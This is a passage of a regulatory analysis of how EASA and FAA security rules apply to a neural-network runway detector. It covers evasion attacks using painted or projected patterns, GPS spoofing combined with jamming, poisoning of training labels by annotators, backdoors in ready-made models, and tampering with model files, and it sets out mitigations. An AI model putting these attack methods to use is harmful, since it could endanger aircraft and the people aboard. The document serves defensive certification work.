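EASA and the subcommittee address different aspects of poisoning and extraction. EASA's objectives IS-01 to IS-03 require the applicant to find these risks, reduce them and check the result. The subcommittee knew of this work, since it cites a draft of EASA's concept paper, but its complaint is about industry guidance. A standard would have to tell the detector's maker who may change a label, what records to keep and how many pictures a second person should check. EASA's objectives do not go into such detail, so the subcommittee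 can be right that a method is missing even though EASA already imposes the duty.

EASA and the subcommittee do disagree about whether certification can go ahead in the meantime. EASA has the better legal argument, because its means of compliance are voluntary. The subcommittee is right that approval requires evidence, but that evidence does not have to follow a published standard.

How much the warning matters depends on the design. The maker of the runway detector could rely on an independent check against satellite navigation and on the pilot's view of the runway, instead of proving that the network resists every attack. If the maker connected the network to an autopilot and removed the independent check, it would need evidence about the network itself, and would have no agreed method for producing that evidence. A large manufacturer might be able to develop a method with EASA, but a small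 company would find that much harder.

EASA has mostly postponed the question of models doing the work of licensed people, because its first rules keep a person involved who can still notice some errors. In the remote or unattended operations that EASA explores in the proposed Issue 03, a model would do that work, and the applicant would need the guidance that the subcommittee requested in 2024.

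## Whether an adversarial input counts as an unauthorised electronic interaction

CS 25.1319 and the FAA's proposed rule apply only to intentional unauthorised electronic interactions (IUEIs). Malware that alters the runway detector's images is clearly an IUEI. A pattern painted beside the runway may not be, although it can cause the same false deviation.

### The definition, clause by clause

The definition covers a "circumstance or event with the potential to affect the aircraft" through human action involving unauthorised access, use, disclosure, denial, disruption, modification or destruction of information or aircraft system interfaces. A note includes the effects of external systems but excludes physical attacks.

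The most detailed official explanation of "unauthorised electronic interaction" comes from the working group whose 2016 report supplied the wording for EASA's rule. The FAA announced the group's task in a Federal Register (2015) notice. The group explained the term word by word and gave examples. Regulators still refer to this explanation, although it is advice rather than law.

The requirement of intentional human action separates attacks from equipment failures, software errors and honest mistakes. According to the working group, the intention lies with the person who writes malware, not with a mechanic who unknowingly loads it. A pattern that a saboteur painted therefore meets the requirement, but an old marking that happens to confuse the network does not, even if the two look identical in the camera image.

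Commenters on EASA's draft rules questioned this limit. In EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2019-01* (2020), Bryn Jones commented that the effects of an attack on avionics may look the same as those of space weather. The UK Civil Aviation Authority objected that the term left out unintentional threats. EASA rejected the objection and referred the authority to the working group's explanation.

The working group calls an event "unauthorised" if the system's definition or function does not permit it, so the designer's plans matter more than the law. The training slides in EU-LAC APP's *Cybersecurity in Aviation and ATM insights COCESNA ACCSA* similarly distinguish "unauthorised" from "unlawful". A farmer may be entitled to paint a barn roof near the airport, but the effect on the detector could still be unauthorised.

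The working group counts as an IUEI any attempt to use a vulnerability to modify a system's availability, integrity or confidentiality. An evasion attack fits that description, since it exploits a weakness in the neural network to corrupt its output. The detector's designer did intend the camera to accept whatever light arrives from ahead, which suggests that the light from a painted pattern is authorised, but the group's examples of IUEIs also include misuse of a system's designed functions to cause harm.

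The "electronic" requirement is harder to meet. The group explains that "electronic means digital, not electrical", which excludes analogue attacks on digital hardware but includes digital attacks through analogue connections. A camera is a borderline case because it converts analogue light into digital pictures.

A picture in the detector's memory is clearly information, but it is less certain that the lens is an aircraft system interface. The working group describes the security perimeter as including the parts through which external sources can affect a system, and a camera fits that description. However, the group's examples are Ethernet ports, wireless transceivers, network protocols and similar links. When first assessing a piece of equipment, the group suggests asking about electrical and radio interfaces and whether they exchange digital data. An applicant who relied on those questions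 might never consider what is in the camera's view.

The reference to external systems helps bring an attack with a projector within the definition, because a projector is a system outside the aircraft, but it doesn't help with a patch of paint, which is not a system in any ordinary sense.

### Physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming

The FAA words the exclusion in two ways in its proposal. A footnote giving the definition for the rulemaking excludes "physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming", while the explanation of section 25.1319 excludes "physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming".

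The wording "such as" makes jamming an example of a physical attack, so an attack can be physical even if the attacker only directs energy at the aircraft from a distance. Light is also electromagnetic radiation, so a beam aimed at the camera could fall under the same exclusion.

If the wording is "or", jamming is a separate exclusion, and "physical attack" can keep its ordinary meaning of damage done by hand or with a tool. Consisting of radiation would then not be enough to make a projected image a physical attack. The applicant would still have to consider whether the image was electronic and whether it blocked the camera as jamming blocks a radio.

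The footnote is the better candidate for the definition, because the FAA presents it as one and takes it from RTCA's glossary. The other passage looks like a paraphrase, and the FAA may not have intended any difference. The FAA could clarify this in a final rule.

Neither version clearly treats paint on the ground as a physical attack. The working group excluded people who gain physical access to an aircraft and damage it, for example by contaminating fuel or cutting wires, but someone who paints a field has no such access. The main obstacle to counting the paint as an IUEI is that it is not electronic.

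EASA's wording does not settle the question either. AMC 20-42 uses the term IUEI without defining it and refers readers to a EUROCAE glossary, ER-013. In replies to comments, EASA referred one commenter to ED-202A, which also excludes physical attack and jamming, and the UK authority to the 2016 report. European and American applicants therefore rely on much the same explanation, and none of its examples involves a scene in front of a camera.

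### Four attacks on the runway detector

The table applies the definition to four attacks. The reasons follow below.

| Attack | Where the attacker interferes | Is it an IUEI? |
|---|---|---|
| Altered image data | Aircraft network | Yes |
| False satellite navigation signal | Radio receiver | Yes, unless it is only jamming |
| Light projected at the camera | Lens | Unsettled for a computed pattern, no for dazzling |
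| Pattern painted near the runway | Ground | Probably not |

Suppose the camera sends its pictures to the detector over a network shared with other equipment, and malware in one of those units changes some of the image data on the way. This attack is an IUEI because it modifies information digitally without authorisation, and the working group counts every event attributable to malware. There is a serious argument against counting it only if the camera has its own cable. The attacker might then have to open the aircraft and tamper with the wiring, which starts to resemble the excluded physical access.

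Conventional security can also stop an attack that alters pictures between the camera and the detector. The camera could attach a cryptographic check value to each picture, and the detector could reject any picture whose value did not match, however small or cleverly chosen the change was.

The detector does not use radio signals, but its maker might add an independent check against satellite navigation. EASA distinguishes jamming, which prevents a receiver from locking onto satellite signals, from spoofing, which feeds it counterfeit ones. It has seen a notable increase in both since February 2022, particularly around conflict zones. An attacker who spoofed the aircraft's position could make the check reject correct guidance or accept a false runway position.

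The case for treating spoofing as an intentional unauthorised electronic interaction (IUEI) is strong. The working group lists it as an example, and the FAA names digital data from GPS as a source of vulnerabilities. A spoofed message is also digital, even though it travels by analogue radio.

Spoofing is an IUEI, although it can be argued that the attacker does not break into anything because the receiver is designed to accept any signal in the right format. Jamming remains excluded. The working group notes that some regulators leave connections with governmental systems out of the assessment because they accept the security of those systems by other means. It recommended a separate review of the standards for communication and navigation equipment. These points affect only who should deal with spoofing and under which standard.

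This is a problem if an attacker combines methods. Someone could jam satellite navigation to disable the independent check and use paint to mislead the camera. Both acts might fall outside the definition of an IUEI, although together they could be more dangerous than an attack that falls within it.

Whether projected light counts as an unauthorised electronic interaction depends on what the light does. A lamp that dazzles the camera resembles jamming, since it overwhelms the sensor and stops it from working. It is an analogue attack on digital hardware and falls outside the definition.

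A projector that casts a computed pattern into the lens is closer to spoofing, because it puts false content into the data. The pattern starts as a digital file in an external system and ends as part of a digital picture, so it can be argued that the light is only an analogue link between two digital systems. But the projector sends no digital message for the camera to decode, and under the FAA's "such as" wording any hostile beam may count as physical. The case for treating the projection as an electronic interaction seems slightly stronger, because the attack works through the information it introduces. However, the working group was writing about data links, so an applicant should agree the classification with the regulator in the certification plan.

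For the painted pattern, an applicant could again point to misuse of a designed function and exploitation of a vulnerability. The working group also says that an attack's origin does not matter and that the attack need not arrive over a wired or wireless connection. The group excludes "purely" physical attacks, but the applicant could argue that this attack is not purely physical, since the attacker may have used a computer to work out the pattern.

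A painted pattern is probably not an IUEI, because nothing digital reaches the aircraft and the only digital step on board is the camera's normal operation. If that were enough, every misleading object in the camera's view would be an electronic interaction. The group's point about connections does little to support the opposite view, because its example is a USB stick, which carries digital data.

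The answer changes if the attacker first steals the parameter file from the maker's server to compute the pattern. The working group counts unauthorised reading of data as an IUEI, so the threat scenario contains one even though its final step is applying paint. An attacker who trained a similar network on public pictures, and hoped that the same pattern would fool both, would not need to steal the file.

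The same change *δ* could reach the network through a cable, a beam of light or a painted field. The display would show the same false deviation each time, but only the change sent through the cable is certain to fall under the security rule.

### Attacks that fall between the rules

Section 1309, the general rule on equipment and systems, excludes intentional failure, which is partly why the working group recommended a separate security rule. A deliberately painted pattern could therefore fall outside section 1309, and also outside section 1319, the security rule, if it does not count as an electronic interaction.

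John Connolly of the engineering firm Atkins suggested adding unauthorised electronic interactions to EASA's version of section 1309. EASA replied that it might propose a reference to section 1319 in a future amendment. Such a reference would not cover adversarial inputs made with paint, because it would rely on the same definition of an unauthorised electronic interaction.

The gap is wider on small aircraft. EASA also said in its replies that cybersecurity considerations would not be mandatory for aeroplanes in the three lower certification levels of CS-23, which carry up to nine passengers. The maker of a detector for such an aircraft might not have to carry out a security assessment in Europe, even for malware.

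Objective IS-01 in EASA's 2024 concept paper avoids the problem because it does not mention IUEIs. In the accompanying means of compliance, EASA describes evasion as an attacker finding small changes to the input that cause large changes to the output. The applicant does not first have to decide whether those changes are electronic, so it would have to consider altered data, projected light and paint.

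IS-01 expressly requires applicants to address threats introduced by machine learning, and evasion through the physical scene is one of them. An applicant could object that these objectives cover only IUEIs because EASA bases them on AMC 20-42, whose risk assessment is limited to IUEIs, but the express requirement in IS-01 makes this objection unpersuasive. The case for covering evasion is weaker because the concept paper is not binding and lists evasion only among aspects that the applicant "could address".

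The description of evasion is also narrow because it refers to "small perturbations". A full-size decoy runway laid out in a field would be a large change to the picture and might deceive a person too. It would not fit that phrase, but the applicant should still assess it under the general wording of IS-01.

EASA's approach of starting from the effect is better for learned components, because pilots and passengers face the same danger however the false picture arises, and an attacker can choose a route that the rules don't cover.

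### Treating hostile pictures as a robustness problem

Another way to avoid the question of what counts as electronic is to treat hostile pictures as a robustness problem. The applicant would have to show that the detector copes with misleading pictures, whatever their cause. This would be part of learning assurance, which EASA already links to security. Under its security objective IS-03, EASA refers applicants to the means of compliance for LM-13, an objective on the trained model's robustness, for testing against evasion with adversarial cases.

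With this approach, one test can cover both markings painted by a saboteur and old markings that happen to look similar. The approach also works on small aircraft where the security provisions are not mandatory, and it does not require investigators to prove intent.

The working group considered a comparable approach to security in general, treating an attack as a "particular risk" that an aircraft must withstand, like lightning or strong radio fields. Members and outside stakeholders disagreed strongly. The group recommended a separate rule, but concluded that applicants could handle security much as they would a particular risk.

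The comparison with lightning also shows the weakness of the approach, because an attacker, unlike lightning, can study the aircraft and look for its weakest point. Ordinary robustness tests use disturbances that engineers expect to occur without an attacker. EASA asks for stability tests of the finished model with fluctuations such as sensor noise, and robustness tests with cases such as snow, fog and inputs from outside the expected range. A detector could pass all of these tests and still fail on a pattern designed to defeat it.

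Existing software standards do not fill this gap. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, found that applicants could meet all the objectives of DO-178C for a neural network at design assurance level D, the second lowest. Their approach relied on conventional robustness tests, which use abnormal inputs, such as a brightness of 300 for a program that expects values between 0 and 255. In an adversarial picture, every brightness value can lie within the normal range, and only the combination is harmful.

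Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise does not help either. Dmitriev and colleagues explain that a neural network's code has a very simple structure and that its behaviour depends on the parameters. They cite an earlier experiment in which one randomly chosen input exercised 100% of the code. A tester could therefore reach full coverage with a single picture of a runway and learn almost nothing about how the network handles other pictures.

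### Why average performance says little about an attack

The bounds on a network's error that EASA describes are averages, so learning assurance aims to keep this value low:

average of *L*( *f(x; θ)*, *y* ).

An attacker instead tries to make the loss *L* as large as possible. If *S* is the set of changes the attacker can make, the relevant value is

average of max *L*( *f(x + δ; θ)*, *y* ), with the maximum taken over all *δ* in *S*.

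The first value can be very small while the second is large, because the attacker needs only one harmful change that works on the chosen approach.

A simplified calculation shows how large the difference can be. For small changes, the movement of a detected corner is roughly

*f(x + δ; θ)* − *f(x; θ)* ≈ Σ *gᵢδᵢ*,

where *δᵢ* is the change to one number in the picture and *gᵢ* is the corner's sensitivity to that number. Assume that all *n* sensitivities have the same size *a*, though some are positive and some negative, and that each number changes by *ε*.

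If the changes are random noise, most of their effects cancel out, and the corner typically moves by about *εa*√*n*. An attacker who knows the sensitivities can choose each change so that the effects add up, which moves the corner by *εan*, or √*n* times as far. The detector's picture contains 786,432 numbers, so the factor is about 887. If noise moved a corner by a tenth of a pixel, an attack of equal strength could move it by almost 89 pixels, more than a sixth of the picture's width.

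Paint beside the runway affects only part of the picture. If it covered 1% of the picture's numbers and changed each by as much as sensor noise does, the corner would move by about 0.9 pixels. But paint can alter brightness far more than noise. If noise changed each number by 2 and paint changed it by 40, the corner would move by about 18 pixels.

Real networks are less regular than this. Sensitivities differ, the approximation becomes unreliable for large changes, and a painted pattern has to work as the aircraft's distance and viewing angle change. These limits can make a physical attack much harder than the calculation suggests, but average performance is still not a good measure of resistance to attack.

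The software that tracks the runway from frame to frame protects less well against a painted pattern than against random errors. If random errors affected one frame in 10,000 independently, the probability of three wrong frames in a row would be one in a trillion. A painted pattern is present in every frame, so the errors are not independent and this calculation does not apply. The tracking software might even treat the repeated error as confirmation.

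Input monitoring has a similar limit. A monitor that checks only for conditions outside the operational design domain (ODD) will not flag paint on the ground. A more elaborate monitor could compare the picture with the training pictures and flag unusual patterns. That would make an attack harder, but an attacker with a copy of the monitor could look for a pattern that causes a network error without triggering an alert. Monitoring is more useful against dazzling, which changes the whole picture.

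Robustness tests are therefore useful against evasion only if the testers search for the worst change in *S*, as an attacker would. The testers also need a realistic description of *S*, which learning assurance alone does not provide. Someone has to determine, through a security assessment, who can reach the land around the runway, how large a pattern they could lay out unnoticed and what they know about the network.

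Applicants can combine the two processes. The security assessment would describe what an attacker could do, and the learning assurance team would test the network against those attacks. EASA's reference from IS-03 to LM-13 supports this division of work, and in AMC 20-42 EASA already calls for tests from an adversary's perspective when necessary. For the detector, *S* might include sheeting up to ten metres across on unfenced land under the approach. The maker can test the detector against such sheeting whether or not a regulator would call it an electronic interaction.

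## Poisoned training data and the organisations that must prevent it under Part-IS

Someone can poison a runway detector's training pictures from an office, years before the detector is used, whereas an attacker who paints a pattern beside a runway has to act near the place and time of the approach. Suppose a survey company photographs runways in the spring, its employees mark the runways' corners in the summer, and the detector's maker trains the network in the autumn. Certification takes two more years, and the first owners install the detector the following summer. An employee who falsified labels would have finished the attack three years before anyone flew with the detector.

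A risk assessment drawn around the finished aircraft can easily miss this attack, because nobody breaks through the security perimeter.

Tests of the finished network can miss the attack too. Suppose the survey company marks both the training pictures and the test pictures, and an employee shifts every corner by the same distance *b*. If the true position is *y*, the label is *y* + *b*, and a well-trained network learns that

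*f(x; θ)* ≈ *y* + *b*.

The network's error is close to zero when measured against the supplier's labels, but it is *b* when measured against the real runway. EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* calls for test data that shares no data point with the training data. That separation does not help if the same people labelled both sets.

EASA therefore treats an organisation's own processes, such as design, production and maintenance, as a further source of security risk. It refers applicants to the two EU regulations called Part-IS for the risks from these processes.

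### Where the product rules stop

The product rules do not exclude poisoning. An intruder who changes stored training images modifies information without authorisation, and the change could affect the aircraft, so the act fits the definition of an IUEI. But CS 25.1319 does not prescribe how a company should run its data store or supervise its suppliers.

Part-IS covers the whole company. According to EASA's Q&A *Information Security (Part-IS)*, companies with security procedures for a certified product must add organisational procedures that also protect the product's connections with other organisations.

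Poisoning can still go unnoticed if each team relies on the other to catch it. The engineers who assess the detector may assume that the security department protects the pictures, but that department may guard the server that holds them without knowing that a shift of three pixels matters.

The July 2025 amendment to EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.D.OR* describes how safety and security assessors should work together. The safety assessors explain the system and its hazards. They also set a target for the likelihood of a successful compromise and state how much uncertainty they can accept. The security assessors reply with the likelihood they have achieved, its uncertainty and any new threats they have found. The exchange continues until the risk is acceptable.

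For the detector, the safety team would explain that misplaced runway corners produce a false deviation on the display, and the security team would identify everyone who could move a corner. This is a good way to discover the risk of poisoning but is less helpful for quantifying it, because the maker has little basis for estimating how often annotators take bribes or intruders reach training data. If the uncertainty stays too large, the maker will have to limit the harm in the aircraft, for example with an independent check on the runway's position.

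### Who has to comply, and since when

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1645* (2022) has applied since 16 October 2025 to approved design and production organisations, aerodrome operators and the companies that manage aircraft parking areas. Implementing Regulation 2023/203 has applied since 22 February 2026, according to EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Information Security* (2024). It covers airlines, maintenance companies, training organisations, air traffic services and others, and the authorities that oversee them.

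There are two regulations because the Commission can adopt rules on initial airworthiness and aerodromes by a simpler procedure, without a vote by member states. EASA says the Commission meant to issue both together, but a publication problem delayed the second. The rules now also cover ground handling companies, whose requirements EASA added to its collected edition in December 2025.

Part-IS does not apply to design and production organisations that work solely on ELA2 aircraft, a class that includes simple aeroplanes of up to 2,000 kilograms. It also exempts producers of parts intended exclusively for such aircraft. A company that made its runway detector only for these aircraft could therefore fall outside Part-IS, although its network would be just as easy to poison. If it also sold a version for heavier aircraft, it would have to comply.

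An organisation can also ask its authority for a derogation if its work poses no security risk to aviation safety. EASA's examples are makers of carpets and interiors. A detector maker would be unlikely to qualify, since EASA names software and avionics among the products that matter for safety. EASA's guidance does not allow partial exemptions, so a company cannot ask to be exempted from only the duties that affect its data suppliers.

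Part-IS covers only information security risks that could affect aviation safety. Theft of training images is a commercial matter if a competitor copies them to save money, but it is a safety risk if an attacker uses them to train a similar network and design an evasion attack. The maker will rarely know the thief's purpose, so it should assess both possibilities.

Part-IS is also broader than the product rules because it covers analogue threats. EASA explains that the regulations refer to "information security" instead of "cybersecurity" to include them. The maker must therefore consider someone who swaps a hard disk on its way from the survey aircraft, or an annotator who takes a bribe, whether or not the act is electronic.

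EASA expected companies to have only the basic elements of a system in place on the first day, including defined responsibilities and a risk management process. It gives the organisations it oversees 18 months to make their systems fully operational. If that period began in October 2025, it ends in April 2027, so some design organisations may still be building their systems in December 2026.

### The duties, applied to the training pictures

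Both regulations use the same numbering for their duties, from point 200 to point 260. Point 200 requires an information security management system, a systematic way of setting up, running, reviewing and improving security. According to EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Annex II (Part-IS.I.OR)* (2023), this system covers every role, process and information system that may contribute to a safety consequence. For the detector, that includes the tool for marking corners, the picture store and the account on the rented computers, even though none of them is on the aircraft.

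Many technology companies hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for information security management systems. EASA accepts an existing system as a starting point if the company adds aviation safety to its risk management. If the survey company shows the detector's maker an ISO certificate, the maker learns that its supplier manages security systematically, but not whether anyone has considered what a false label could do to an aircraft's approach.

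**Risk assessment (point 205).** The maker identifies what is exposed to attack and where its work connects with that of other organisations. EASA prescribes no method or risk matrix. The assessors can start from the safety consequence or from the assets, and EASA recommends combining the two. If they start from a false deviation, they would work back to the labels and might notice that an annotator can falsify them with only normal access. If they start from the picture store, they might find an old administrator account that is still open.

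**Risk treatment (point 210).** The maker must reduce the risks it finds unacceptable. Insurance does not meet this requirement because it pays for accidents but does not prevent them.

The maker could calculate a digital fingerprint of every picture and label on delivery, keep the list on a separate system, and compare the fingerprints before training. This would reveal later changes, but not labels that were already false on arrival. To find those, a second person could mark the corners again in a random sample. If a share *p* of the pictures has false labels and the second person checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is about

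1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose an attacker has mislabelled 200 of 100,000 pictures. Checking 1,500 pictures gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, if the checker recognises every false label. If the attacker mislabelled only 20, the chance falls to 26%. The right sample size therefore depends on how few mislabelled pictures an attack needs.

The maker also needs a plan with deadlines. Under the July 2025 guidance, the head of the design organisation, or a delegate, accepts these deadlines. If a measure against a risk that could make aircraft unsafe is late, the maker should document the reason and inform the authority. The head may accept the delay only if other protection is in place. For example, the maker could have two people mark every new picture until the fingerprint system is ready.

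Under points 215 and 220, employees must have a way to report security events internally, and the company must detect incidents, respond and recover. Suppose the maker finds in a log that one account changed 200 label files on a Sunday night. It would block the account, stop training, restore the labels from a clean copy and find out which versions of the network were trained on the altered labels. EASA wants companies to handle vulnerabilities in a similar way. If the maker discovers that former contractors can still change labels, it should respond even without evidence that anyone has done so.

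Under point 230 (external reporting), the maker must report incidents and vulnerabilities that may affect aviation safety. EASA does not prescribe a reporting tool, but the reports should be compatible with ECCAIRS 2, the European system for aviation occurrences. In Switzerland, safety-relevant cyber incidents go into both ECCAIRS and a national cyber reporting hub, while security-relevant ones go only into the hub, according to slides from the civil aviation office (FOCA, 2026). The maker may not know at first whether poisoning is relevant to safety, because that depends on whether the altered labels were used to train a network already in service.

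**Contracted activities (point 235).** This point covers only contractors that do security management tasks, such as a firm that watches the maker's servers for intruders. The survey company delivers pictures, so the maker has to deal with it under point 205. A contractor can do most of the work of implementing Part-IS, but the maker remains accountable.

**Record-keeping (point 245).** The company must protect its stored records from damage, alteration and theft. It is less clear whether the training pictures count as records. EASA's objectives for learning assurance help because applicants who meet them place the collected data, the final data sets and the tools that transformed them under configuration management, which includes version control, archiving and a retention period.

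The remaining points cover staff, a security manual, the authority's findings, changes to the management system and its continuous improvement. According to the 2025 guidance on staff, the usual lists of security skills focus on standard information technology, so a company may have to adapt them to the technology it uses. A maker of neural networks would need staff who understand data poisoning as well as firewall configuration.

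EASA's *Part-IS.D.OR* (2025) dates these amendments to 24 July 2025. The revised passages on the management system, derogations, risk treatment and staff skills do not mention AI. The duties are general enough to cover training data, but a company that knows little about machine learning would not learn from these passages that labels need protection.

### Suppliers, public data and ready-made models

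Most of the detector's training data comes from outside the company that must comply with Part-IS. The table shows how much influence the maker has over each source.

| Source | Does Part-IS bind the source? | Can the maker set security terms? | What the maker can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's own survey flights | Yes, if the maker is covered | Yes | Every step from camera to training set |
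| Survey company | Not without an aviation approval of its own | Yes, by contract | Deliveries, and records if the contract allows |
| Rented computers | Usually not | Partly | Data before and after use |
| Public data set | No | No | The pictures and labels |
| Ready-made model | Usually not | Rarely | The model's behaviour and documentation |

EASA allows organisations with a supplier outside Part-IS either to put controls in place within their own company or to require the supplier to do so by contract. For the survey company, a contract might require individual accounts for annotators, a log of every change and the right to inspect both.

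A contract works less well further down the supply chain. The survey company may pass the marking to another firm, which may employ freelancers. The maker may be a software company that has no aviation approval and sells its network to an avionics firm that does. Part-IS would then bind only the avionics firm, which might have no direct contract with anyone who handled the pictures.

The concept paper adds little to this. EASA accepts outsourced labelling and asks the applicant to decide what data quality the supplier must achieve. A supplier could meet a target of 99.9% correct labels while one dishonest employee falsified the remaining 0.1%. EASA's provision ORG-05 is more useful against such an attack because it calls for a process through which suppliers and workers can report possible vulnerabilities or bias. An annotator who noticed odd labels would then know whom to tell.

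Cloud providers may have duties under the NIS 2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, but complying with NIS 2 does not by itself satisfy Part-IS. The detector's maker must still consider what could happen to its pictures on the provider's machines.

For a public data set, there is usually nobody to sign a contract with, so the maker has only its own controls. It can inspect the pictures and relabel them. With a ready-made model, the maker can check less, because the training data may be secret or lost. EASA allows applicants who use a commercial model to rely on its documentation for several training objectives. The applicant has to collect only a new test set, which will not reveal a backdoor unless it contains the trigger.

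The impact assessment that EASA requires for a reused model covers its intended behaviour, ODD, performance, documentation and any legal restrictions. It does not cover who could have tampered with the model or its data, so the applicant has to address that under the security objectives. EASA also asks applicants to deactivate a commercial model's unused functions. A backdoor is in effect an unused function, but the applicant can deactivate it only if it knows the backdoor exists.

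Further training on the maker's own pictures may not remove a backdoor from an existing network. EASA explains that developers who adapt such a network generally freeze its early layers, which detect simple features such as edges and colours, and retrain the later ones. Any part of the backdoor in the frozen layers would remain unchanged. For a safety-related detector, training from scratch on data with a known history is easier to justify, if the maker can afford it.

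### Pictures collected before the rules applied

A company that began collecting runway pictures in 2021 had no duty under Part-IS to protect them at the time. The compliance dates in the regulations do not exempt older material that the company still uses. If the 2021 pictures could affect the safety of a detector trained today, they belong in the company's current risk assessment.

A fingerprint calculated in 2026 can show that nobody has changed a picture since then, but not whether anyone changed it in the previous five years. If the company kept no logs, it may be unable to find out who had access. In its 2023 guidance, EASA stresses that companies should consider security early when designing their processes, because adding it later does not bring the same benefits.

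The maker could compare the stored pictures with the camera's original files, if these still exist. It could also check the labels against the positions of the runway corners on the ground, which are often public. If the survey aircraft recorded its own position and attitude, software can calculate where each corner should appear in the picture. Labels that differ from the calculation by more than the expected measurement error would need to be reviewed. This check is stronger than asking another person to mark the corners, because an attacker would also have to falsify the flight recordings or the published positions.

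Under EASA's learning assurance objectives, the applicant should also be able to trace every data set to its source and reproduce every operation on the data. If the maker cannot do this for its older pictures, the safest course is to leave them out of training, or at least out of the test set.

### Poisoning discovered after certification

Suppose that two years after the detector was certified, the survey company discovers that an intruder had access to its labels during the original project. Nobody has reported a false deviation. The maker has to work out which pictures the intruder could have changed, which versions of the network were trained on them and which aircraft carry those versions. This may take days with good records, but without them the maker may have to treat every version as suspect.

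Part-IS and the product rules then apply together. Under Part-IS, the maker handles the incident and reports it if it may affect safety. Under Part 21, the EU's rules on design and production, the holder of the design approval investigates whether there is an unsafe condition and what action is needed. EASA can then issue an airworthiness directive, which requires owners to act by a set date.

Deciding whether the condition is unsafe will be hard. Engineers can reproduce the effects of a known flaw in a conventional program, but investigators who suspect a backdoor may not know what the trigger looks like. They would then have to base their decision on what the intruder could have done. As a precaution, EASA could require owners to switch the detector off, which is acceptable for an advisory system on an aircraft that can land without it.

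Replacing the network takes longer. The maker must clean the data, retrain the network and repeat the tests, because retraining can change the network's behaviour even where the labels were correct. EASA notes that design organisations may need new criteria for classifying changes to approved designs that involve AI.

Under EASA's provision ORG-03, organisations should also use in-service data to look for problems and declining performance. This could reveal a constant shift in the labels, since many aircraft would report deviations in the same direction. It is much less likely to reveal a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

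### ORG-02 and EASA's plans for Part-IS

Provision ORG-02 of EASA's concept paper connects Part-IS with machine learning. Under it, organisations should continuously assess the security risks in the design, production and operation of an AI application. EASA wrote the provision in 2024 to prepare organisations for the Part-IS regulations, which now apply, but ORG-02 itself is still not binding.

In the accompanying means of compliance, EASA suggests two kinds of threat scenario. The first is unauthorised alteration of the training, validation or test data. The test data matter because an attacker who controls them can hide a poisoned network from its developer. The second is denial of service, either through data in an unsuitable format or through a "sponge example", an input designed to make the model compute for too long to be useful.

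The word "unauthorised" should cover a dishonest annotator's alterations. The survey company authorises its employees to mark corners correctly, so falsifying them is unauthorised even though the employees' access is authorised.

ORG-02 adds no legal duty to Part-IS, but it shows how EASA understands the regulations. The concept paper states that complying with them will require organisations to manage security in all three phases, and gives "data poisoning in development" as its example. A detector maker that ignored its labels would struggle to persuade EASA that it had met point 205. The maker must still decide how to protect the data and how much checking is enough, the kind of detail the Aerospace Industries Association found missing.

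Other provisions apply to the maker as an approved design organisation. Before applying to certify its first learned component, the maker would have to ask EASA to approve a significant change to how it assures its designs. EASA expects AI to affect almost all of a design organisation's processes, including supplier supervision and record-keeping. EASA could therefore use this request to examine how the maker protects its data before any particular detector is ready.

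EASA plans to amend Part-IS in its AI rulemaking but gives no specific reason, only the general objectives of making AI trustworthy and allowing its use across aviation. Part-IS is a natural candidate for amendment because it applies across most of aviation and already covers the organisations that would train or use AI.

Of the two Part-IS regulations, EASA's list of regulations to amend includes only Regulation 2023/203, which covers airlines, maintenance companies and air traffic services. It omits Regulation 2022/1645, which covers the design organisations most likely to train a runway detector. EASA may have used "Part-IS" as shorthand for both, or may plan to reach design organisations through the rules on initial airworthiness, which are also on the list. If EASA amended only Regulation 2023/203, an airline that trained its own maintenance model could face more specific duties than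 the company that designed the detector.

Any amendment may also be modest, because EASA did not plan to include information security requirements for organisations in its second AI proposal. EASA could still add examples of poisoning to the Part-IS guidance. This would be quicker than changing the regulations and would help companies that have never worked with training data.

### What American rules require instead

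The FAA's special conditions and its proposed section 25.1319 cover the product. They do not require an applicant to run a permanent security system for its data or to let the FAA inspect one.

In March 2023, the US Transportation Security Administration also ordered certain airports and airlines to separate their networks, control access, monitor for intrusions and install security updates. These measures could protect an airline's maintenance laptops, but they do not cover a survey company's labels.

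Part-IS applies to American companies only in part. EASA explains that a foreign airline does not have to comply as an operator, but any maintenance or training branch with its own EASA certificate does. Whether a repair station approved under an agreement between the EU and another country must comply depends on the terms of that agreement. An American detector maker with no European approval would therefore deal with poisoning through the product assessment, unless the FAA asked for more in an issue paper or a European customer did in a contract.

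## Tampered models and keeping protection current in service

After training, the runway detector's network is a file of numbers that a mechanic loads into an aircraft. Aviation already has detailed methods for protecting such files, so model tampering fits the existing security process better than poisoning or evasion does. Changing the file without permission is clearly an intentional unauthorised electronic interaction (IUEI), because it modifies information electronically. The attacker also has to reach a server, a laptop or a loader, and an ordinary risk assessment covers all three.

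A model's parameters need protection against tampering even though no programmer wrote them. The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), in *Civil Aviation Software Cybersecurity Recommendations* (2022), counts firmware and aviation databases as software that needs this protection. A navigation database resembles a parameter file, since both consist of values that conventional software reads.

### From the maker's server to the aircraft

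AIA recommends that the supplier sign software before putting it into storage, so that nobody can alter the stored copy unnoticed. Each company that receives the file checks the signature on arrival, and the maintenance company always checks it again just before loading. The last check detects changes made at any point after signing, including during months in an archive.

The loader relies on a certificate, a digital document that ties a public key to its owner. If a thief steals the maker's secret key, the certificate's issuer can revoke the certificate and add it to a revocation list. A loader with an old copy of the list would still accept the thief's file. AIA lets operators decide how old the list may be. If an airline allows 30 days, a thief could keep using a stolen key for up to 30 days after the issuer revokes the certificate.

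ARINC, which publishes avionics standards, describes the signing methods in ARINC 835. The current edition, *Guidance for Security of Loadable Software Parts Using Digital Signatures* (2025), applies whether the file travels over a network or on a disk. ARINC 827 defines a signed digital crate for files. AIA warns that the crate suits a transfer between two points. If the maintenance company unpacks the crate on arrival and discards the security file inside, the company has nothing left to check before loading the files.

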